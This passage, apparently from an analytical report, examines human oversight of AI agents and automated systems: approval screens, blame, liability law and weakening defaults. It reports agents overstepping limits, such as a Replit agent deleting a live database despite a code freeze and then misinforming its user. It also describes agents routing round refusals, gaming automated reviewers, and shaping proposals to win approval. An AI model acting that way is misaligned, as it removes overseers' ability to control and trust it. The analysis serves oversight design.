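
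Laux and Ruschemeier reply that Article 14 requires effective oversight, so a provider should have to check whether its measures work. This is a sensible reading, though no court has yet confirmed it. But a provider could comply by designing a system that encourages overseers to reject too many recommendations. This would harm both the bank and the applicants when the recruiter rejected good ones.

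Proving a breach would be difficult. Suppose a rejected applicant sues, and the record shows that the recruiter confirmed the software's low ranking. The recruiter may have over-relied on the software, or may have read the application and agreed with the ranking. A single decision rarely shows which happened, and re-creating the recruiter's working conditions in an experiment would be slow and expensive. There is also no standard test for over-reliance.

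The court would also need to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a provider whose fairness limit requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's. If the software picks four of ten men and three of ten women for interview, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the limit. The bank might still consider the outcome fair, and EU discrimination law depends more on context than on a fixed ratio. The recruiter also wouldn't see the shortfall in any single application, because it appears only when the two groups' selection rates are compared.

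Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that expert testimony is the most practical evidence for now. An expert could examine what the overseer knew about automation bias, or check the time stamps of her decisions for signs of inattention. A planted-error test would provide better evidence, but it works only for errors that everyone agrees are errors. They suggest that testing each arrangement could be the "gold standard", though they expect little support for making it compulsory. Their main proposal is that harmonised standards should refer to the current state of research, possibly through a checklist that psychologists have verified.

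### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The EDPS takes a broader view and lists twelve assumptions about oversight that it considers mistaken or at least unsafe. It does not discuss the Patriot, but the case is a good trial of the list:

| Assumption | Did it hold for the Patriot crews? |
|---|---|
| The system will operate in the conditions its designers expected | No, the design suited heavy missile attacks and not skies full of friendly aircraft |
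| It will hand unusual cases to a person | No, the Tornado appeared as a missile and not as a doubtful case |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | No, the Army taught crews to trust it |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises | No, by Hawley's account of the F/A-18 |
| Operators have the authority to decide | Yes, at least formally |
| People and machines work better together | Nobody has shown this for classifying aircraft |
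| Operators have adequate means to override | Only partly, since automatic mode offered few points at which to intervene |
| Explanations improve oversight | Unknown |
| Oversight can make up for the system's faults | The Army assumed so and never tested it |
| Operators know what to do | In routine drills, yes |
| Operators are able to do the task | Hawley doubts that anyone can stay vigilant for so long |
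| Operators have suitable intentions | Nothing suggests otherwise |

The list shows how oversight can fail but doesn't measure how often it does. The EDPS illustrates it with well-known failures, including the Boeing 737 MAX and Australia's automated welfare debts. The ninth entry is the most useful for a buyer. A vendor that says a person will catch the system's mistakes is making a claim about how often that person catches them, and should be able to provide the figure.

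### What the approver of an agent's action needs

Someone approving an agent's action needs to see the exact action, its effects, and evidence from a source other than the agent's summary. The table compares two invented approval screens for the agent that assumed files with the same name were duplicates.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "Delete 214 duplicates" | Permanently delete the 214 files on this list, all from the Clients folder |
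| Effects | Nothing | The folder has no backup, and colleagues opened 31 of these files this week |
| Evidence | "I checked that these are duplicates" | A byte-by-byte comparison found an identical copy of 171 files outside the list. The other 43 share only a name with another file |
| Choices | Allow or refuse | Delete the 171, inspect the 43, or refuse everything |

The agent's statement on the first screen would read the same whether it was right or wrong, but the comparison on the second screen would differ if the harness runs it without relying on the agent. If the agent writes the comparison, it may again match files by name and confirm its own mistake. Asking a second AI model to review the summary has the same weakness as asking a second Patriot battery. A second model that opens the files is a better check, although both models may miss the same errors.

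An independent check can catch errors that an agent would miss when asked to confirm its own proposals. Suppose an agent makes 100 proposals, of which 10 are wrong. If it confirms all 100 when asked, 10% of the confirmed proposals are still wrong, so the confirmation has added nothing. If a separate check flags 8 of the 10 wrong proposals and 5 of the 90 good ones, 87 proposals pass, and only 2 of those (2.3%) are wrong. The approver can then spend her time on the 13 flagged proposals, 8 of which are wrong.

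Such checks cost money to build, and some actions have no convenient one. A program can easily compare two files, but it is harder to automate a check on the tone of an email to an angry customer. For the email, the approver has to supply the independent evidence, by reading the customer's messages or drawing on what she knows about him. The EDPS suggests that, when there is time, operators can record their own judgement before seeing the system's. The bank's recruiter could do this with a sample of applications. An agent's user usually has nothing to judge until the agent proposes something, but she can write down beforehand what must not change, such as any signed contract. These precautions matter more if an agent might mislead its user, a possibility discussed in a later section.

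An assessor can find out whether approvers lack time or information by running a planted-error test in three versions. In the first, approvers work as usual. In the second, they see the same screen but have as long as they like. In the third, they can also open the original files and messages. If they catch 3 of 20 errors in the first version, 4 in the second and 16 in the third, more time barely helps, and the company should change the screen. If they catch 3, 15 and 16, the screen is adequate and the approvers need fewer approval prompts.

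### Whether better explanations would be enough

Vendors often propose a cheaper remedy, having the system explain its reasons, but experiments only partly support it. The EDPS describes a 2021 study in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, some with a machine-learning system's recommendations and various explanations. When the recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose significantly less accurately. Bansal and colleagues (2021) also found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that they can reduce it when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people have an incentive to be right.

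Simplicity seems to help in one study and do harm in another. A plausible reason is that an explanation helps when it makes the proposal easier to check, but does harm when it only makes the proposal easier to believe. For example, a recruiter who is told "This applicant scored low because of limited experience" may find that reasonable and not read the application. If she is told "The software found no employment after March 2023, see page 2", she knows which page to check, and may find there that the applicant was on parental leave.

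The Patriot software could have truthfully told the crew that shot down the Tornado that the object was flying like an anti-radiation missile and had not answered the IFF query. That explanation would probably have made them more confident. It would have been more useful to tell them that the system had not checked the unencrypted codes, which were missing, and that its criteria covered missiles Iraq was not known to have. A designer can put the same kind of information on an agent's approval screen. "I did not compare the contents of these files" would give the user a better reason to refuse than any explanation of why the agent proposed deleting them.

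## Checking who can refuse and who gets the blame

A reason to refuse is useful only to an approver who is free to act on it. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to give overseers authority, but an assessor can learn little about that authority from a job description. The assessor can learn more by asking what consequences an approver faces for refusing and what the refusal changes.

### A check for authority

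Refusing often takes an approver longer than approving. Suppose the bank's recruiter can confirm one of the software's rankings with a click, but has to fill in a six-minute form to override one. She has 30 seconds for each of 300 applications. If she overrides ten rankings, the forms take an hour, which leaves 18 seconds per application. She is allowed to disagree, but each override leaves her less time to find the next mistake. Requiring a manager's countersignature can have the same effect, and so can a daily target that leaves out overridden cases.

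A manager may also refuse without penalty but have no effect, as when Priya, the letting company's property manager, refuses a repair and the agent books a cheaper one without asking her. The company can find out how common this is by tracing every refusal from one month. Suppose its managers refused 40 unsuitable jobs. In 22 cases the agent got the same work done another way, for example by splitting it into two jobs below the £500 limit. In 6 cases a director wrongly overruled the manager. Only the other 12 refusals (30%) stopped the work. If a planted-error test had shown that managers refuse 80% of bad jobs, they would prevent only about 24% (0.8 × 0.3).

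Most of the evidence for this check already exists somewhere in the organisation:

| Question | Record | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Does a refusal need more signatures than an approval? | Workflow settings | Only overrides go to a manager |
| Does it take longer? | Time stamps | Two seconds for a yes, six minutes for a no |
| Does it count against the approver? | Targets, appraisals, bonus rules | Refused cases count as unfinished work |
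| Does the action stay refused? | The agent's tool calls after each refusal | The same result through a different command |
| Who overrules refusals, and why? | Override log, messages | The same manager every time, with no reason given |

Someone still has to read the individual cases, because a director may be right to overrule a manager, and an agent that finds a safe alternative after a refusal has done what it should. Requiring a second signature for a refusal can also be reasonable where refusing is dangerous, as when an air defence crew might let a real missile through. The requirement is worrying when an equally dangerous approval doesn't need a second signature.

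If the log contains no refusals, the company can run a drill. It picks five harmless proposals and asks an approver to refuse them without telling her manager about the drill. If she then gets three phone calls and a reminder about the two-day target, that pressure explains why she never refuses anything.

### The moral crumple zone

An approver with little power to refuse can still get the blame afterwards. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people may misattribute responsibility to a human "who had limited control over the behavior of an automated or autonomous system". The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology.

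Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Two workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water to the steam generators, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then opened and jammed, so cooling water drained away. Backup pipes could not replace it because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed that they were closed.

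The operators had no direct reading of the water level either. They inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout, so they concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. The presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but it also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish points out that managers had known for weeks that the pipe caused trouble and had kept the reactor running. They had also told workers to take shortcuts when testing the valves.

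The second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight computer stopped protecting the aircraft against a stall. One of the two junior pilots pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The aircraft climbed too steeply and stalled.

The cockpit then made recovery harder. The nose rose so far that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and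 had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports nevertheless concentrated on the pilots.

Elish's best evidence that such an arrangement protects the technology comes from certification rules. An autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can be at fault. A US regulation also makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and it has stayed the same for decades while computers have taken over most of the flying.

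Her evidence from the press is weaker. She quotes American headlines about famous accidents, but headlines do not establish whether a manufacturer escaped the consequences. Three Mile Island profoundly affected the American nuclear industry, so blaming the operators did not protect the industry very well.

Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. A New York Times headline in 1986 attributed a fatal dose to a "Computer Mistake". She explains the difference partly by timing, since the public learned of these accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. If she is right, an operator is most likely to get undeserved blame in the first days after a well-publicised accident, and a company's early statement about "human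 error" deserves little weight.

### Blame and control need separate evidence

To call someone a moral crumple zone, an assessor has to establish both that the person had little control and that others blamed them. Either can be true without the other:

| | Others blame the operator | Others do not blame the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Little control | The operators at Three Mile Island | The technicians who used the Therac-25; Captain Rogers of the Vincennes |
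| Enough control | An approver who had the files and a free afternoon, and clicked without looking | The same approver, if the company calls it "an AI error" |

The case of Rogers shows that an organisation can't take the fact that nobody has ever got into trouble as proof that its oversight works. An operator who gets blamed may also really be at fault. Elish herself accepts that the Air France pilots had enough information to react.

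Many cases don't fit neatly into one row. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had misclassified her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. The safety driver's job was to watch the road, but police said she had probably been streaming a television show. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She deserved some blame, since she could have looked up. But criminally charging only her is much harder to defend, because Uber had chosen to rely on a person staying alert for hours while a computer drove.

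### Who took the blame when agents deleted things

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was building an application with an AI agent made by Replit. According to Fortune (2025), he had declared a code freeze, a ban on all changes, and had told the agent not to proceed without human approval. The agent still deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data.

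The agent also wrote that it had panicked. That is poor evidence of what went wrong, since the agent had just misinformed Lemkin about the backup. A better explanation is that Lemkin had refused every change in advance, but his refusal was only an instruction, and the agent still had access to the live database.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted the blame, calling the deletion "unacceptable" and saying it should never be possible. The company began separating test databases from live ones and building a mode in which the agent can only plan. NDTV reports that Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Not everyone agreed about who was at fault. The Stack, a technology news site, ran a headline about a "vibe coding CEO" who deletes a production database. But Replit controlled the agent's access and took responsibility for the deletion, so this was a failure of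 control without a moral crumple zone.

Amazon responded differently to an outage in December 2025 at its cloud division, AWS. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a live system. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, which cited four people familiar with the matter, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee described this and another outage as "small but entirely foreseeable".

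Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the outage affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had enquired about it. It called the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the other event happened elsewhere in Amazon. The company also said Kiro asks for authorisation by default, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*.

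The two accounts of the December outage are largely compatible. Someone gave a role too many permissions, and an agent with those permissions chose to delete something. Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script could have done the same damage with the same access. But "user error" is an odd name for the cause when Amazon built the agent, ran the system and employed the user. Calling it that takes the blame off the agent, which Amazon also sells to customers, and so protects the technology in the way Elish describes.

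Whether the engineers were a crumple zone depends on what they controlled, which the public record does not settle. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the tools reportedly had operator-level permissions and nobody required a second person's review. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* mentions that managers had set a goal of 80 percent weekly use and tracked adoption closely. An engineer who preferred to work by hand may therefore have risked missing a target. Amazon could answer most of these questions from its records, starting with who granted the role and whether Kiro asked before deleting anything.

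The company's fixes are better evidence of the cause than its wording. It made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that one careless user was not the whole problem.

A similar dispute followed in March 2026, after four serious incidents on Amazon's shopping site in a week. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, recounts a Financial Times report that an internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon said only one incident involved AI tools, and that in that one an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent took from an outdated internal wiki. It again called this a user error, but added that its systems had let the error have a "broader impact than it should have". The engineer did make the change, but other people had left the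 wiki out of date and connected an agent to it.

Other users can blame the user too. In September 2026 a developer told Claude Code to work on copies of his files and leave the originals alone. The first ten tasks went well, but while cleaning up after the eleventh, it followed 614 folders that were really pointers to the originals and deleted 48,218 working files in under two minutes. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), most people who replied to him on Reddit said it was his own fault for ignoring basic practices such as regular backups. They had a point about backups, which he controlled, but he had no comparable control over how the agent treated the pointers.

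### Who answers for a mistake in war

Criminal law in war has a doctrine that works in the opposite direction to a moral crumple zone. Under command responsibility, a superior can answer for the crimes of people below him. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, applies it to a military commander when three things are true:

1. forces under his effective control committed a crime that the court can try, because he failed to control them properly;
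2. he knew, or should have known, that they were committing it or were about to;
3. he did not take all necessary and reasonable measures in his power to prevent it, punish it or report it.

The second condition is demanding, because a commander can't defend himself merely by not asking. But the doctrine applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, and most mistaken strikes are probably not crimes. The Statute's offence of attacking civilians requires intent. An officer who approved a wrong target after 20 seconds, honestly believing it was right, would be hard to convict, and if he committed no crime, his commander isn't liable under this rule. The commander can't be liable for a crime by the software either, because a program cannot commit one.

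Victims who only want compensation face other obstacles. Families of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and the companies that had helped build the Aegis system. In 1992 a federal appeals court rejected both claims in Koohi v. United States. American law bars suits against the government over its forces' combat activities in wartime, and the court held that the manufacturers had the same protection. In 1996, eight years after the shootdown, the United States agreed to pay the Iranian victims' families $61.8 million as part of a settlement with Iran, without accepting legal liability. No court ever ruled on whether the Aegis displays were defective.

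### Who answers for a mistake in civilian life

Civilian victims can at least sue a manufacturer, and EU law is about to make this easier when the product is software. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable, even if they were not careless, for damage from defective products, expressly including software. After a correction in May 2026, it applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive.

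National parliaments have to turn the directive into law by that date, and some will miss it. Januschewsky (2026) wrote in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put a bill to parliament. Until Austria passes a law, its courts cannot normally apply the directive directly against a company.

Article 13 of the directive matters a good deal for approvers, because it says that an act or omission by a third party does not reduce what a manufacturer owes. Suppose the leak in flat 14 ruins the tenant's piano, and he sues the vendor of the repairs agent, which is a new product covered by the directive. He must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them. The vendor can argue that its agent was not defective, but it cannot reduce what it owes by showing that Priya approved the wrong repair.

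The same article works differently when the approver is the victim. If someone approves "delete 214 duplicates" on her home computer and loses her family photos, a court may reduce or refuse her compensation because she was at fault. An approval prompt could help the vendor defend itself against its own customer's claim. She could reply that courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, and that a vendor can easily foresee people approving dangerous actions, as most of Anthropic's testers did. This is a good argument, but no court has ruled on it yet.

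The directive also helps claimants with evidence, since many claims about complex software would otherwise fail for lack of it. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose the evidence it has. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions, but it cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

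Its main limit is the kind of loss it covers:

| Loss | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| The tenant's piano | Yes, if the agent was defective |
| Family photos | Yes, but the owner's own fault may count against her |
| A company's customer database | No, because only natural persons can claim and data used for professional purposes is excluded |
| Money that an agent sent to the wrong account | No, because lost money alone is not on the list of damage |
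| The salary of a job applicant whom the software wrongly ranked last | No, for the same reason |

Most agent incidents in the news involve business data or services, so the directive would not have helped. In April 2026, an agent deleted the database and backups of PocketOS, a start-up. Its founder largely blamed the cloud provider, whose system let one command erase both without confirmation, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. In such cases, the contracts between the companies usually decide who bears the loss, and the party that writes the contract tends to bear less of it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves losses caused by an AI agent with the customer.

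The rejected applicant would have to sue the bank under national rules on fault or discrimination. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with fault-based claims. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the proposal would have created a rebuttable presumption that the AI system had caused the damage, and let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a year later, members of the European Parliament were divided over whether to bring such rules back. EU law therefore makes it easier to sue the company that sells a defective agent than the organisation that gave its approver 30 seconds per case.

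### Whether a named person takes more care

Many managers would defend having a named approver on the grounds that people are more careful when they know they will have to answer for a decision. An experiment published in 2000 by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick supports this. People worked with an automated aid that sometimes failed, and those who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of automation bias. Elish also considers it reasonable to hold people accountable, since nobody can hold a machine to account in a way that serves justice.

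However, the people in that experiment could check the aid against other instruments. Care helps much less when there is nothing to check against. If a company plants 20 errors and only 5 are visible on the approval screen, an approver who examines every prompt perfectly will catch 25%. Threatening her with dismissal cannot raise that figure, but it may well lead her to refuse everything doubtful or to keep notes to protect herself later.

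Blaming the approver also makes other people less careful. If the letting company's directors expect Priya to take the blame for a bad repair, they have little reason to pay for a better approval screen. The argument for holding a named person responsible applies at least as strongly to the directors, because they set the terms of her work. Priya should answer for a job she approved with the tenant's message and photo in front of her. But when the company assigns blame for the wet wall in flat 14, it should start with the people who decided she would never see the message or photo.

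## Checking whether the standard falls with use

The checks so far assess oversight at one moment. An organisation can pass all of them in January and fail them by December without anyone deciding to weaken its oversight. People may have come to accept less checking as enough, or the approvers may have got worse at checking.

### How a routine becomes the norm

Scholars of international relations have mostly studied norms, or standards of appropriate behaviour, that come out of public debate. Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, argue that norms also come out of practice. They distinguish fundamental norms, which concern what is morally right, from procedural norms, which concern what works well inside an organisation, such as acting efficiently or obeying orders. Their argument runs roughly like this:

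1. Armed forces develop, test and use a weapon, and settle into a routine for it.
2. The routine becomes the proper way to do the job because it is efficient.
3. When someone later asks what a fundamental norm such as human control requires, the routine supplies the answer.

Bode and Huelss call this "silent norm-making" in a later book, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022). Their main case is air defence, where Bode and Watts found that operators had gradually become passive supervisors.

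A reduced human role can seem adequate because people compare it with past or current practice rather than with what the task requires. Suppose the operators of a missile battery once had a minute to assess a target, and successive upgrades cut this to 40, 20 and then 10 seconds. At each upgrade, the commander compares the new procedure with the previous one and sees a modest change. A recruit who joins at 10 seconds has never known anything else, and an inspector finds that other batteries work the same way, so nobody checks whether 10 seconds is enough time to judge a target.

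Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, extends the argument to loitering munitions, which are uncrewed aircraft that circle over an area and then crash into a target. Most manufacturers say a person stays in control, but many of these weapons appear able to attack without one. The Turkish company STM once advertised its Kargu-2 as having "both autonomous and manual modes". After a UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used it autonomously, the company said an operator fully carries out its missions. Bode warns that armed forces may eventually let such weapons attack without a person just because they can. She thinks states lowered the standard unintentionally, over decades, and wants policymakers to choose one explicitly.

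The theory has some support, but routine behaviour alone does not prove that a norm has changed, since people can do something every day and still think it inadequate. Better evidence is that even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted systems such as Phalanx as probably under meaningful human control. However, a norm can also come before practice. Bode and Huelss themselves point out in their book that states banned blinding lasers before these weapons were fully operational.

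### How Claude Code stopped asking

According to the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, Bode's project compares military systems with similar civilian ones because the underlying technology is largely the same. Coding agents allow a quicker test of the theory than air defence does, because the agents' defaults have changed within a year. The table lists these changes in order for Anthropic's products. In auto mode, a classifier allows or blocks actions, and the user sees few prompts.

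| Date in 2026 | Starting point for a user who changes nothing |
|---|---|
| Until March | Claude Code asks before every file write and shell command |
| Late March | The same, but customers on the Team plan can choose auto mode as a preview |
| 14 August | Auto mode, for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| 22 October | Anthropic announces auto mode as the default in most Claude apps on these plans from the following week |
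| Late November | Auto mode, for new Claude Code sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor on every plan |

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, called the old setting "a safe default" and recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. An administrator also had to approve auto mode first, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. By August, Anthropic presented auto mode as at least as safe as manual review on every measure it had tested, but still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

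Users had started avoiding permission prompts before Anthropic changed the default. By June, about half of active command-line users had written rules to avoid some of the prompts, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. About 62% had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Anthropic then cited users' habits as a reason for changing the default. This is close to the process that Bode and Huelss describe. So is the appeal to efficiency in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's site, where Vorwerck (2026) writes that reviewing every command "becomes the bottleneck" once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

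Anthropic's choice of comparison also fits the theory. The company tested whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". That is a sensible test for choosing a default, because the new default replaces the average user's clicking. But it makes a bad habit the benchmark. Anthropic did not compare auto mode with a reviewer who sees five prompts a day and has good evidence for each.

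The parallel fails on one important point, because Anthropic set this norm openly. It announced the change, published its reasons and let users switch back. It also tested the classifier before making it the default, and had Apollo Research, a safety organisation, attack it. Apollo's synthetic attacks got past the classifier 12% of the time at first and 7% after improvements. When checking is reduced, an assessor can therefore ask whether someone measured the effect beforehand. The August default passes this test, whatever one thinks of the measurements, but a developer's decision to allow every Python command because the prompts annoy her fails it.

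The current product also makes it easy to leave manual approval. According to Anthropic's documentation, the approval prompt for a shell command can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", and the first option under a finished plan is usually to approve it and continue in auto mode. Organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, still start in manual mode.

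### What other developers did

OpenAI introduced a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions by agents inside the company. The agents took 9,280 of these within a sandbox, a restricted area where they need no approval. In manual mode, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a user. The automated reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. In four of those seven cases the agent found a safer way to continue, so three of the 10,000 actions led to a question for a person.

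A September version of OpenAI's documentation recommends starting with the mode that asks for approval, and users of the desktop app have to turn on automatic review in the settings.

Microsoft's editor, VS Code, has a mode called Autopilot, in which agents approve their own actions. Techzine, a technology news site, reported that version 1.124 enabled it by default for all users, which seems to mean that everyone can now select it, because users set their starting level separately. An early test by Visual Studio Magazine (2026) shows why many would choose Autopilot. In the ordinary mode, the agent stopped nine times during one task and 13 during another, partly to check word counts, and the reviewer wrote that this "can get old real fast".

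Some changes have also gone in the other direction. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) announced in June that company administrators can stop its Copilot agent from skipping permission prompts automatically. So agent products don't yet share a default, but a common design is emerging in which a program reviews most of the risky actions and a person sees the rest. OpenClaw, an agent framework that people run on their own machines, also offers this design.

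### Whether defaults could shape the law

The EU AI Act does not define "effectively", so product defaults could influence what the word comes to mean for human oversight. This is an inference from Bode and Huelss's theory, and nobody can observe the effect yet because Article 14 does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. By then, auto mode will have been a default for almost 16 months.

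The influence would probably come through harmonised standards, because a committee describing adequate oversight is likely to look at existing products. An expert witness might also tell a court that an arrangement is normal in the industry. If most products refer three actions in 10,000 to a person, a bank whose system refers 30 will look cautious, even if nobody reads the requests.

A little evidence suggests that expectations about oversight form early. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) analysed 698 discussion threads from two new Reddit communities about agents, almost all from their first eight days. Both communities talked about human control but meant different things by it. People who ran agents were mostly concerned with permissions and limits, while those on a forum about a social network for agents were more concerned with trust and legitimacy.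 Eight days of discussion can't show whether these meanings last or whether anyone acts on them.

The Act limits how far defaults could lower the standard, because it requires oversight by people and a classifier alone cannot satisfy it. The SCHUFA ruling also suggests that the Court of Justice will look at what people do with a system's output. Defaults could also raise the standard. If ordinary products automatically stop most dangerous commands, an organisation that relies only on a hurried employee may find it harder to call its oversight effective. In either case, an assessor should not accept common practice in place of a catch rate.

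### Bainbridge's irony of automation

Even if the standard stays the same, the people expected to meet it may become less able to. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when the automation fails. Taking over requires more skill than routine work, but the operator gets less practice because the machine does the routine work. Bainbridge also warned that the first people to supervise an automated plant rely on skills they gained by running it by hand, which their successors will not have. A company may therefore see no decline until its experienced staff leave.

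The new defaults for agents come close to her description. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. In OpenAI's example, a person was asked three questions, all about actions that the automated reviewer had refused and the agent could not work around. Fewer prompts should reduce approval fatigue, but the remaining ones are harder, and users have had less practice at answering them.

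Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) go further than Bainbridge in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". On their account, someone who spends the day approving an agent's work does less of the searching, doubting and comparing needed to judge it. She also loses track of what the agent is doing, so even a simple fault becomes hard to find.

AI agents add a feedback loop that Bainbridge's plants did not have, because developers often train AI systems on people's reactions. Suppose users approve an agent's proposal to "delete 214 duplicates" 98% of the time, but only 80% of the time when the agent adds that 43 of the files merely share a name with another file. If the developer counts approvals as successes, training will favour the first description, even if no developer intends this and although the second is more useful to a careful approver.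 The agent's proposals then become easier to approve, which makes users less careful, and their approvals go into the next round of training.

### What researchers have measured so far

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, and its evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others:

| Claim | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| People accept wrong suggestions from automated systems | Many experiments show this |
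| Experienced developers take shortcuts when checking coding agents | Researchers have observed this, for example developers who assume that an agent will do what its plan says |
| People prefer and trust models that flatter them | Experiments show this for chatbots |
| Writing essays with a language model reduces connectivity in the brain | Initial evidence, which says little about supervising agents |
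| Months of supervising agents lower a person's catch rate | A prediction |
| Training on approvals makes proposals easier to approve and harder to check | A prediction, which Mitchell and colleagues call a "potential" loop |

Anthropic's finding that testers caught fewer planted commands late in a session does not confirm the fifth claim. The testers may have been tired, and a night's sleep could have restored their attention, whereas it would not have reversed a loss of skill.

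The closest measurement comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that had introduced an AI aid for colonoscopy. It covered only examinations that doctors carried out without the aid. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before the aid was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients may explain part of the drop, and looking for growths is a different task from approving an agent's actions. But a drop is what one would expect from Bainbridge's argument, and this one appeared within months of the aid's introduction.

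The feedback loop is harder for outsiders to assess because it depends on how companies use approvals in training. Automated review may have the same problem, since an agent could learn to write requests that satisfy the reviewing program. Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI monitors Codex for attempts to game its reviewer and stops a session after repeated refusals.

### Signs to track over several months

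An organisation can detect a decline only if it recorded where it started. Bode recommends first stating what the people in the arrangement are for, such as correcting errors, stopping the system in an emergency or remaining accountable. After that, the bank from the earlier example could measure its recruiters in the first month and repeat the measurements twice a year. The signs in this table are adapted from Mitchell and colleagues, and the figures are invented:

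| Sign | Month 1 | Month 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time spent on an application | 95 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Rankings that recruiters override | 8% | 3% |
| Cases in which they ask a question or open another document | 30% | 9% |
| Planted errors caught | 28 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| Correct decisions on a set of applications without the software | 82% | 81% |

The first two rows prove little alone, since recruiters may have become faster with experience and may override fewer rankings because the software has improved. But they now catch only half as many planted errors as in the first month. Neither experience nor better software would explain that drop, and it is too large to be likely by chance. The last row suggests that the recruiters can still judge an application when they have to, but have stopped checking the rankings, so the bank should examine their workload and habits first. If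 the last row had fallen to 65%, they would have been losing the skill.

Bode (2026), in *The Life Cycle of AI in the Military Domain (Part 2)*, argues that cross-checking a system's output against other sources helps people challenge it and protects them from losing their skills. A fall in the third row's figure may therefore be an early sign that people will lose those skills, as well as a sign that the standard is already falling.

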